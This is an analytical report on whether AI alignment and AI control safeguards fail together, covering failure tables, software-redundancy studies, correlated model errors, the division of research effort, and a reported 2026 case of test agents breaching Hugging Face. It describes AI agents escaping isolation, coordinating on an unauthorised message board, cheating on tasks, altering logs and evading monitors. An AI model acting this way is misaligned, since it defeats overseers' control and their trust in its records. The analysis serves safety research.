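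His version of the argument requires very capable AI systems. He says that human-level systems could not verify such agreements. Less capable systems might cooperate in simpler ways, but a company can limit the damage by using some safeguards that involve no second AI system, such as RLHF with human raters or representation engineering.

### Competition between companies

Safeguards cost money and can make a system slower or less capable. Dung and Mai call these drawbacks a safety tax. A company that fears falling behind its rivals may refuse to adopt a safeguard, however well it works. One company's caution may not be enough to prevent a disaster. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky assumes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In that case, reliably detecting that a system was planning to kill people would achieve little,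 because a less careful developer could go ahead.

Competition may not remove every safeguard, because several are cheap. Companies have commercial reasons to use RLHF anyway, and representation engineering needs little extra training. But if competition removes only the expensive safeguards, companies are left with the cheap ones, and the cheapest training methods have much the same weaknesses. Competition could therefore leave a set of safeguards whose failures are more correlated, without making any single safeguard worse.

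Politics can change how much companies are willing to pay. Dung and Mai also suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, could develop the more expensive techniques.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai assess seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Besides the five already described, they consider iterated amplification and Scientist AI. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals in the world.

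Six of the conditions match the causes above, with emergent misalignment in place of the shared training process. The seventh is dangerous generalisation, in which a system behaves well in training but applies the wrong lesson in new situations. In the table below, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable. Brackets show where their text conflicts with their own table.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability gain | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking not much easier than doing | Dangerous generalisation |
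|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes (discussion: no) |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear (text: yes) | no | unclear | no | no | no |
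| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no (text: yes) | no (text: yes) | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share nearly all their failure modes. In the table, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A company that used all three would still face five conditions, any one of which could defeat them all. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate covers early deception, to which representation engineering is vulnerable, and representation engineering covers most of debate's weaknesses. The only definite weakness the table shows for both is dangerous generalisation.

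The disagreements between the paper's text and table affect some of these comparisons. The closing discussion describes representation engineering as vulnerable only to early deception, but both the detailed analysis and the table include dangerous generalisation as a key weakness. Iterated amplification has two failure modes in the table but four in the text, and Dung and Mai recommend it, along with Scientist AI, partly for having the fewest. Even by the table, representation engineering has no more failure modes than iterated amplification and costs far less. These discrepancies appear in both the October 2025 preprint and the July 2026 proceedings version.

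Dung and Mai want public projects to pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, in line with their preference for techniques that fail in different ways. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable of the two because it doesn't need people to break down every task. They want AI companies to study how to fit debate into the usual training process, so that representation engineering could serve as a further layer. They also prioritise research on how systems generalise from alignment training, because six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to failures in this generalisation.

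### From a table to a probability

The table shows which failure modes techniques share, but it doesn't measure correlation, because it doesn't estimate how often each condition holds or how likely a technique is to fail when it does. Suppose two techniques share six failure modes, each present in 1 per cent of situations. At least one of the six is then present in at most 6 per cent of situations. Another pair might share only one failure mode, present in 30 per cent of situations. Someone counting shared entries would conclude that the first pair is more exposed to shared failure modes, although the second pair encounters one more often.

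The conditions may also occur together. For example, a sudden gain in capability could make both deception and collusion more likely, so the seven columns may represent fewer than seven separate dangers. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their lists incomplete.

The science journalism website Foom made a stronger claim than the preprint, reporting that companies' conventional methods all tend to fail together in certain foreseeable situations. The preprint gives reasons to expect shared failures but does not measure any. Dung's own comments to Foom were more modest. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all said they intend to use defence in depth, but he has found little systematic thinking about what this would require.

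Dung and Mai also cover only one side of the funder's comparison, methods that try to make a system safe through training and design. They set aside monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, which can reduce harm even when alignment is imperfect, though they call these approaches promising because they differ from the techniques in the table. Their general advice to favour methods with different failure modes may therefore support control. But they do not examine how control fails, so the paper cannot settle how to divide money between control and alignment.

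### Why control might survive a failure of alignment

Control is meant to work even after alignment has failed, so discovering that a system is misaligned doesn't contradict the assumptions behind its control measures. Limits on access are the clearest example. A system without the password to a bank account can't empty the account directly, whether it is loyal, confused or hostile.

This design argument applies more to some of the six proposed causes than to others. The table shows each cause's probable effect on control, inferred from how control is meant to work rather than from measurements.

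| Proposed common cause | Likely effect on control |
|---|---|
| Rapid gain in capability | Can defeat limits and monitors that developers built for a weaker system |
| Early deception | Little direct effect, because control already assumes that the system may deceive |
| Shared training process | Can weaken AI monitors with the same training, but not limits on access |
| Work that is too hard to check | Weakens monitoring, and can let harmful work through even when access is limited |
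| Collusion | Can defeat AI monitors, but not limits on access |
| Competition | Can lead a company to drop any control measure that costs speed or usefulness |

Early deception, a shared training process and collusion give good reason to expect several alignment techniques to fail together, but little reason to expect limits on access to fail too. The main reasons for a c that covers alignment and control together are rapid capability gains, work that nobody can check, and competition. Limits on access don't solve the problem of work that nobody can check, because people may still act on it. For example, a company that has a system design a drug will eventually want to make the drug.

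Safeguards with independent designs can still have correlated failures, because more capable systems may be harder both to align and to contain. Suppose alignment and control each fail 10 per cent of the time on the weaker half of systems and 50 per cent of the time on the stronger half, with failures independent within each half. Across all systems, each safeguard fails 30 per cent of the time, and both fail 13 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent if the failures were independent overall. When alignment fails, control also fails about 43 per cent of the time, because the system is more likely to be one of the stronger ones. Independent design removes the correlation that comes from a system's motives, but not the correlation that comes from its abilities.

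Companies can also reduce the correlation between safeguard failures. A company that distrusts its alignment training for a particular system may give that system less access and monitor it more closely. Control would then be strongest where alignment is most likely to fail. This depends on the company noticing the danger in time, which is harder if the system behaves well in tests.

### When does another fallible layer help?

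In an early online debate about confining an AI system, one participant thought that confinement was hardly worth the trouble if safety depended on automatic triggers, since an intelligence beyond the human level would find a way around them. Another replied that defence in depth assumes every layer is fallible. To escape, the system has to beat both layer A and layer B, which must be less likely than beating A alone unless the layers' failures are perfectly correlated or adding a layer weakens the others.

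The first of these conditions is slightly too strict. Layer B adds nothing to A if it fails every time A fails, even if it also fails in other cases. If A fails 10 per cent of the time and B fails 30 per cent of the time, including all of A's failures, the correlation between their failures is only about 0.51, yet B is useless as a backup for A. A second safeguard helps only if it sometimes holds when the first has failed, and a moderate correlation across all situations doesn't guarantee that.

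The second condition covers the problems that Sagan described in nuclear security. A company can address these by testing all its safeguards together, or by not connecting a new monitor to systems that the old safeguards depend on.

The sceptic accepted the logic but thought that the layers' failures would almost certainly be perfectly correlated against such an intelligence, because it would find a single weakness that no human had imagined. The other participant objected that this gave the AI magical powers. Imperfect security has a hole by definition, but the AI won't necessarily find it, and the same hole won't necessarily run through every layer. The arithmetic of layers can't resolve this disagreement, which is the same as the one about containment. Someone who expects a system to find every weakness will set c close to 1, while someone who thinks its knowledge and opportunities will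 be limited can set it much lower.

Another participant thought the two were answering different questions. Several layers of safeguards around a system with badly designed goals are safer than one, but they may still be too weak to justify building the system. A control measure that lowers the risk of disaster from 60 to 40 per cent is well worth funding if a company will deploy the system anyway, but it does not give the company a good reason to deploy.

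## What has been observed about safeguards failing together?

The shared-failure probability c is hard to measure directly because a researcher would need many situations in which alignment had failed, with a record of whether control held in each. The closest available evidence comes from experiments on duplicated software, comparisons of the errors that language models make, and the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents.

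### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority result. Engineers proposed the method in 1978. By the mid-1980s, the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs and disconnected if their outputs differed too much. The case for such designs was based on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

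Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

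Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, only about 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The published data contain a real case of a backup that fails whenever it is needed. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20, from the other university, failed in every one of those cases. Yet version 20 was right 99.9 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between the two versions' failures was only about 0.59. Version 24 failed 260 times but never together with version 8, so on these tests it would have been a perfect backup for version 8.

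About half of the faults appeared in two or more of the students' programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

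Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If the second is right, testing each safeguard thoroughly could reduce every failure rate but make the remaining failures more correlated. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models this trade-off, where debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike.

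The experiment has limits. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and a program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, although the launch decision was the only real output. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The original paper claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. It also cited an earlier finding that about half of the duplicated software systems in practical use in Europe had common faults, so the problem was not confined to students.

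In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini similarly found clear evidence that using different programs improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement about how much. The question has become practical again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many implementations of the same specification.

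### How difficulty makes failures coincide

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate and share no training. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why. Take all the programmers who might have written the software, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. A hard input has a high θ. Now choose two programmers at random, independently of each other. On input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

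P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance. The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second is the extra risk that comes from differences in difficulty. A variance cannot be negative, so programs chosen in this way never do better than independence on average, and they match it only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose θ is 0.01 on 90 per cent of inputs and 0.5 on the other 10 per cent. The average failure rate is 0.059, so independence would give a joint failure rate of about 0.0035. The actual rate is

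0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025,

which is seven times as high. If the first program fails, the second fails 43 per cent of the time, although it fails on only 6 per cent of inputs overall. Nearly all the joint failures happen on the hard inputs, where each further program helps only half the time. A third program therefore cuts the risk to about 0.0125, while under independence it would have cut it to 0.0002.

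The earlier common-cause model is an extreme case of this one, where θ is 1 on a share c of the inputs. The example in which more capable AI systems are harder both to align and to contain follows the same formula, with a variance of 0.04.

On hard inputs, a majority vote can fail more often than a single program. If θ is 0.6, a single program fails 60 per cent of the time and a majority of three fails about 65 per cent. The same effect would apply to a panel of AI monitors that raised an alarm only when most of them agreed, but not to safeguards that can each block an action alone.

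### Safeguards that find different things difficult

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from one pool and work in whatever way they like. A company that combines alignment training with limits on access has instead chosen two methods because they differ. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case by giving each method its own difficulty for each input. The joint failure rate becomes

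P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard. Unlike a variance, it can be zero or negative. Littlewood and Miller point out that different methods could therefore do better than independence.

In the previous example, suppose the second method also has a failure rate of 0.5 on a tenth of inputs and 0.01 elsewhere, but its hard tenth doesn't overlap with that of the first. Each method is no more reliable than before, but they now fail together on only about 0.0011 of inputs. That is about a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent, and less than a twentieth of the rate for two programs with the same hard inputs.

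This is the best theoretical argument for funding control alongside alignment, or for funding an alignment technique with unusual weaknesses. But somebody has to know which inputs each method is likely to fail on, and the experiment with the students showed that separate teams alone won't make those inputs differ. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them. Even so, Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

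Testing can confirm a low covariance only when failures are fairly frequent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. For example, if two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 uses, independence implies one joint failure in 100 million. A tester who ran three million trials without a joint failure could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below one in a million, which is 100 times the rate implied by independence. Trials of safeguards against an AI catastrophe would also have to resemble a situation that has never occurred.

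### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Some AI safeguards use one language model to check another, so it matters whether models from different developers make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

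| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42 per cent | 13 per cent |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. Accuracy was a better predictor on HELM, where more accurate models agreed more on their errors even if they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Using a monitor from another company is therefore weak protection against shared errors.

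According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Its measure of similarity corrects for the models' accuracy and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

The favouritism follows partly from the shared errors. If a judge marks answers against its own, it accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and found that the judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong if its own answer was wrong. A company that used such a judge to supervise a stronger system would get false approvals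 where both make the same error and false alarms where the judge is wrong and the stronger system is right.

These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they are not estimates of P(B given A). Two models could each miss 100 questions, with only one of those in common, and still score 100 per cent by choosing the same wrong option on that one. The comparison with random wrong answers also exaggerates the problem somewhat. A tempting wrong option will attract models that have nothing else in common, and if the answer key contains mistakes, the best models will agree on answers that the researchers count as wrong.

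In a more realistic task in the same paper, 20 models rated how well 60 applicants suited 30 jobs. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. However, the researchers defined an error as the difference from a human rating, so an eccentric human rating would count as an error for every model. In a simulated job market with 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if decisions had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes do not explain the whole gap.

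All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and neither paper tested the case that matters most to the funder, in which an AI system misbehaves while a monitor fails to notice. Still, the results make it a poor default to assume that safeguards relying on several language models fail independently. They provide no evidence about limits on access, which don't depend on a model's judgement.

### The breach of Hugging Face

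In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The models ran as agents, which can carry out long series of actions on a computer. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. The agents got past both restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main cause was a research model the company had never intended to release.

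METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The table combines OpenAI's and METR's accounts.

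| Safeguard | Present in the tests? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Yes | Failed in the agents that joined the attack, but some others refused |
| Isolation from the internet and other agents | Yes | Failed, partly through software flaws that nobody had known about |
| Protections used in OpenAI's products, such as safety instructions, filters and automatic review of risky actions | No | Did not operate |
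| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | No | Did not operate |
| General security monitoring | Yes | Raised alerts before and after the breach |
| Staff response to warnings | Yes | Did not prevent the breach, but stopped the tests afterwards |
| Hugging Face's own security | Yes | Did not prevent the intrusion, but detected it |

Alignment and isolation therefore failed in the same situation, which is a joint failure by any definition. But the incident doesn't show that a full set of safeguards would have failed, because two of the most relevant kinds were absent. OpenAI had left out its usual protections partly to measure the models' full abilities.

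Before the breach, general security monitoring caught what isolation had missed. OpenAI says in its technical report that an alert on June 27 led staff to the agents' activity, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on July 5 exposed a serious compromise of internal software. The company took the software offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. An internal team had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand its significance.

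Monitoring prevents harm only if both the alert and the response to it succeed. In this case the alert succeeded twice, but the response failed at least in part both times. Hugging Face detected the intrusion separately and disclosed it on July 16. Another alert at OpenAI on July 19 led to an investigation, and the next day the two companies found that they had been looking at the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face's detection came too late to prevent the breach, but because the company has its own staff and systems, it was independent in a way that detection by a second team inside OpenAI might not have been.

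### Did the failures share a cause?

OpenAI's reports point to at least three links between the failures, though the company doesn't describe them this way. The first is the decision about how to run the tests. Several safeguards were missing at once because OpenAI had not extended them to this kind of internal work. As with the manager in the earlier model who neglects both safeguards, the remedy is mostly organisational. A funder should be cautious about counting this link as evidence of a common technical weakness, but the link does raise c for internal testing.

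The second link is difficulty, which resembles Eckhardt and Lee's θ. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept trying and looked for ways to cheat, which put alignment and isolation under pressure at the same time. If the tests had contained only solvable tasks, both safeguards would have looked better and much of the correlation would have disappeared.

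The third link is that the failure of one safeguard may have weakened the other. Isolation had already failed during the research model's training, and the agents had used the gaps to communicate and reach the internet. Training sometimes rewarded such behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the later tests. If so, a failure of control damaged alignment, and the two safeguards became dependent even though they worked in different ways. A company could break this link by checking for such failures before it trains a model further.

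None of these explanations comes from a controlled experiment. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the most thorough would involve removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI tested some of the missing safeguards after the incident. In these tests, the instructions and software that surround its models in customer products could reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record the company checked. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

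If these results are right, the additional safeguards did not share the weakness that defeated alignment and isolation, and c for the full set was well below 1. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, which knew what to look for and says it had used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour involved. An alert a day in advance would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on June 27. OpenAI has since set a rule that staff should pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

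METR's report does not confirm these claims, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside its scope. It does raise doubt about one assumption behind monitoring, that the record of an agent's actions is accurate. METR found that the agents had made small alterations in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, whereas OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document resolves the difference.

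For an estimate of c, the whole episode is closer to a single observation than to 700 separate failures, because many of the 700 attacking agents ran on the same model, shared the same flawed environment and influenced one another through messages. One agent that had doubts about an unauthorised action went ahead after another agent posted its approval. Of the 500 or so agents that used the message board without joining the attack, some refused on ethical grounds, but others may have stopped running before it began, so they do not amount to 500 successes for alignment.

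### Which failures become public?

Published incidents are a biased sample, because a company has little reason to report an alignment failure if a monitor stopped the system in time. Suppose alignment fails in 100 situations. A control measure that fails 10 per cent of the time would also fail in 10 of them if the two safeguards were independent, and in 37 if their failures had a correlation of 0.3. If every joint failure became public, along with 2 per cent of the cases in which control worked, joint failures would make up about 85 per cent of published incidents for independent safeguards and about 97 per cent for correlated ones. The true figures are 10 and 37 per cent. A collection of incident reports can therefore look like strong evidence that safeguards share weaknesses even when they don't.

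The breach illustrates this bias. OpenAI's report describes the alert of July 5 and the temporary repair that followed as events leading up to the breach. If the repair had held, this might have been one more case, never made public, in which monitoring caught a failure of isolation. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records, which is about as close to the events as outside investigators can get, but they still depended on the company's invitation. METR acknowledges that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

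A bias in the other direction is harder to correct. If the monitor is the safeguard that fails, nobody may learn that anything has happened, so joint failures that cause no visible harm will also be missing from the record. OpenAI had some evidence of unauthorised communication in May but reconstructed its extent only after the breach, when it searched millions of old records. Because the record omits both near misses, which companies have little reason to publish, and silent failures, which nobody has found, even the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

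## How is effort divided between control and alignment, and how should it be?

Control is a much smaller field than alignment. In July 2026 an author on the forum LessWrong estimated that 5–6 per cent of technical AI safety researchers work on control and 20–25 per cent on alignment. (This is the post that contrasted the powerful opponent control researchers face with the algorithms and data alignment researchers face.) The estimate has two versions, one for established organisations and one that adds independent researchers, fellows and university groups. Both count full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

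| | Established organisations | Wider field |
|---|---|---|
| All technical safety researchers | 750 | 1,500 |
| Control | 40 (5.3 per cent) | 100 (6.7 per cent) |
| Alignment | 180 (24 per cent) | 300 (20 per cent) |
| Alignment researchers per control researcher | 4.5 | 3 |

In both versions, more than 70 per cent of researchers work on neither control nor alignment. Many of them study interpretability or test what models can do. An argument about the ratio between the two therefore leaves out most of the researchers a funder could redirect.

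### How reliable are the headcounts?

The author started from the figures in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) and adjusted them by judgement. That analysis lists 67 active technical organisations with 604 full-time equivalents, growing by about 21 per cent a year. Another year of growth would bring the number of full-time equivalents to about 730, so the author's total of 750 is plausible.

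The split between control and alignment has much weaker support. The analysis puts each organisation in a single category, and only two are under "AI control": Redwood Research with ten people and Luthien with one. The 50 people at the UK's AI Security Institute count as evaluators, and Anthropic's 40 as interpretability researchers. But *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a conference report by the research organisation FAR.AI, says both organisations already had dedicated control teams a year earlier. The analysis also has no category for alignment as a whole. The July author's figures of 40 and 180 are therefore largely guesses.

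Even the total is uncertain, because the analyst estimated each organisation's size intuitively after looking at websites, LinkedIn pages and published work. One reader noticed that the new edition had raised the figures for past years and inferred that the true number today might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than estimated. The analyst replied that part of the change came from a simpler method, which assumes every organisation has had its present size since the year it was founded.

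The ratio of alignment to control researchers depends more on how people are classified than on the total number. In the discussion under *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, one commenter classed the theory of debate as clearly alignment and limits on access as clearly control, but thought that interpretability, anomaly detection and several other topics could be either. If 40 of the 530 people counted in neither group belonged in control, the ratio at established organisations would fall from 4.5:1 to 2.25:1.

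### What do the funding figures add?

Money for AI safety is growing much faster than the number of researchers. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what large funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
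| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

Together these come to $490 million and $1.7 billion, although some money may be counted twice because funders also give through one another. The totals don't separate control from alignment. If giving more than triples while the workforce grows by about a fifth, trained people will be scarcer than money, and headcounts will better indicate what the field can do.

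Public funding is also hard to divide between control and alignment. The AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since announced its first 60 grants, with total funding of £27 million. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, £5.6 million of this comes from OpenAI. The institute's description of alignment research includes keeping AI under human oversight and control, so some of the money could go to control in the sense used here. Applications have closed, and the institute says on the project's page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

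### Why is control the smaller field?

Control's small share of effort probably has partly historical causes, so it does not show that researchers expect control to fail together with alignment. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* argues that people have given too little weight to control as a defence against scheming because they have blurred the difference between control and alignment. Mark Xu, who wrote the post urging alignment researchers to consider switching to control, also blames the older idea of a pivotal act, a single decisive action that would make the future safe. People who expected to need an AI for such an act presumably saw little use in one they could only contain.

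If anything, ease of progress would have drawn people towards control. Redwood Research considers control much more tractable than alignment for reducing the near-term risk from scheming. Xu points out that security specialists already know a good deal about protecting secrets from dishonest insiders, and that researchers can work on control without first settling what deception is. If they are right, control's low share of effort is a mistake or a delay, and recent growth is starting to correct it. About 200 people attended the control conference in April 2026, twice the larger estimate of the field's workforce, but the audience included policy staff and engineers.

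Commercial incentives affect both fields. Like alignment training, some control measures make products more useful. *ControlConf 2026* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which now has a mode where a model decides whether to permit each action, so the user doesn't have to approve every command. Other measures only add cost. The conference's opening talk raised the possibility that the field is short of companies willing to give up capability for safety, rather than short of safety techniques. If so, more research of either kind would achieve less than its supporters hope, because companies wouldn't use the results.

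Progress in control may also be easier to measure. A control test measures whether a model can defeat a safeguard, which depends on its abilities, whereas an alignment test must determine what the model is trying to do. The July author accepts that control gives researchers a clearer target, and thinks that disagreement about why an AI would be misaligned leads to much alignment work that misses the central problem. But the author doubts that passing today's control tests means much, because future systems may behave in ways the testers didn't imagine and work in very different surroundings. A commenter replied that developers will be able to repeat the tests at the critical time, on the real system in its real setting, so researchers should prepare for that now. This is a good argument for some control research, but a weaker one for refining techniques that only suit present models.

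### The case for an even split

Xu's recommendation, posted in 2024, started from the marginal rule that researchers should move between fields until one more of them would reduce risk by the same amount in either. He guessed, without offering a calculation, that this point was close to a 50/50 split among people reading his post. He also told readers working on alignment that there was about a 45 per cent chance they would do more good in control. The two figures agree if about 9 per cent of all his readers already worked on control.

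Xu's main argument is that alignment comes in degrees. Whether people can safely use a system depends on how aligned it is and how aligned it needs to be for the task. Alignment research makes the system more aligned, while control reduces how aligned it needs to be. A partly aligned system under good control could then help with alignment research before anybody has a full solution. Xu also expects control proposals to be easier to defend to outsiders, since security professionals could assess them, while no established profession could assess alignment proposals.

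Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, objected that misaligned systems under control would help little with alignment, because some parts of the problem are philosophically confusing and people would struggle to check an untrustworthy system's work on them. He also thought developers would probably use such systems to control still more powerful ones, making the arrangement more fragile each time. He had similar doubts about alignment methods that work only on weaker systems, but thought those might at least teach researchers something about the harder problem.

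A co-author of Redwood's essay replied that a lot of useful alignment work involves no such confusion. The goal he described is also more modest than solving alignment for every future system. Developers would use control until AI systems can replace the best human safety researchers, then use the controlled systems' labour to build successors that people can trust with the remaining decisions. He thought that reaching about 95 per cent confidence in those successors, through experiments and huge amounts of AI labour, would be difficult but not impossible. Even if that failed, he thought the work could cut the risk by a factor of four.

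He also thinks control may work for systems comparable to decent software engineers that make research ten times as fast, and for systems that outperform top human scientists. He expects it is probably breaking down once systems are even slightly smarter than any human, unless control proves easy or developers apply it very well. The case for control therefore depends on completing the handover to trustworthy successors before then.

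Xu's other exchange was about how to judge a research field's importance. A critic who appears to be John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, accused him of counting small improvements when only work on a bottleneck matters. Xu replied that nobody knows where the bottleneck will be, so each successful line of work rules out one place where it might have been, and he compared this to the Swiss cheese model of safety. The comparison is a little misleading, because in that model one good safeguard is enough, while a bottleneck stops everything however good the other parts are. But uncertainty about the bottleneck is a reason to spread researchers across several possibilities, particularly when few people have worked on one of them.

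### Slop and later systems

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth distinguishes early transformative AI, meaning the first systems able to greatly speed up research, from superintelligence, which is far more capable than people. He describes control research as dealing with scheming by the early systems. He considers 2–20 per cent a sensible estimate of the chance that such scheming succeeds, but believes most of the danger lies elsewhere.

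In the scenario Wentworth considers typical, a company asks an early system how to align a superintelligence. The system produces slop, research that looks sound but is wrong, without any intent to deceive. Nobody can safely test the answer, because that would require building a superintelligence. The company's researchers have spent their careers on weaker systems and don't notice the error, so the company trusts the answer and goes ahead. In some of the variations he lists, the system flatters the researchers by defending their favourite ideas, or managers simplify a good plan until it no longer works. Even if somebody correctly establishes that the early system isn't scheming, its answer may still be wrong.

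Some commenters expected AI systems to show their quality first in fields such as physics. Wentworth replied that a system can do excellent work where answers are easy to check and still produce slop where they are hard to check, because training in those areas rewards it for exploiting its evaluators' predictable mistakes.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the essay a reasonable account of control's limits, but found it very unconvincing as an argument that control should get less than about 20 per cent of safety research. He thought it was robustly good to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research. He admitted that he had not justified in detail his estimate of how important this is, but thought the burden of proof was on people who would ignore the problem. He also disputed the essay's description of the field, arguing that control includes getting useful research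 out of a scheming system and probably reduces risk from moderately superintelligent systems too.

Eight months later Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Evidence about current systems only partly bears on this disagreement. According to *ControlConf 2026*, OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents had detected other misbehaviour but no scheming, but speakers at the conference largely agreed that most of the risk is still to come.

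The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which agents apparently looked for ways to cheat on their tests, suggests a different weakness in Wentworth's case. Alarms and limits on access can prevent harm from systems that aren't scheming. Commenters under the essay had already made this point. If they are right, he undervalues control even if early scheming is rare.

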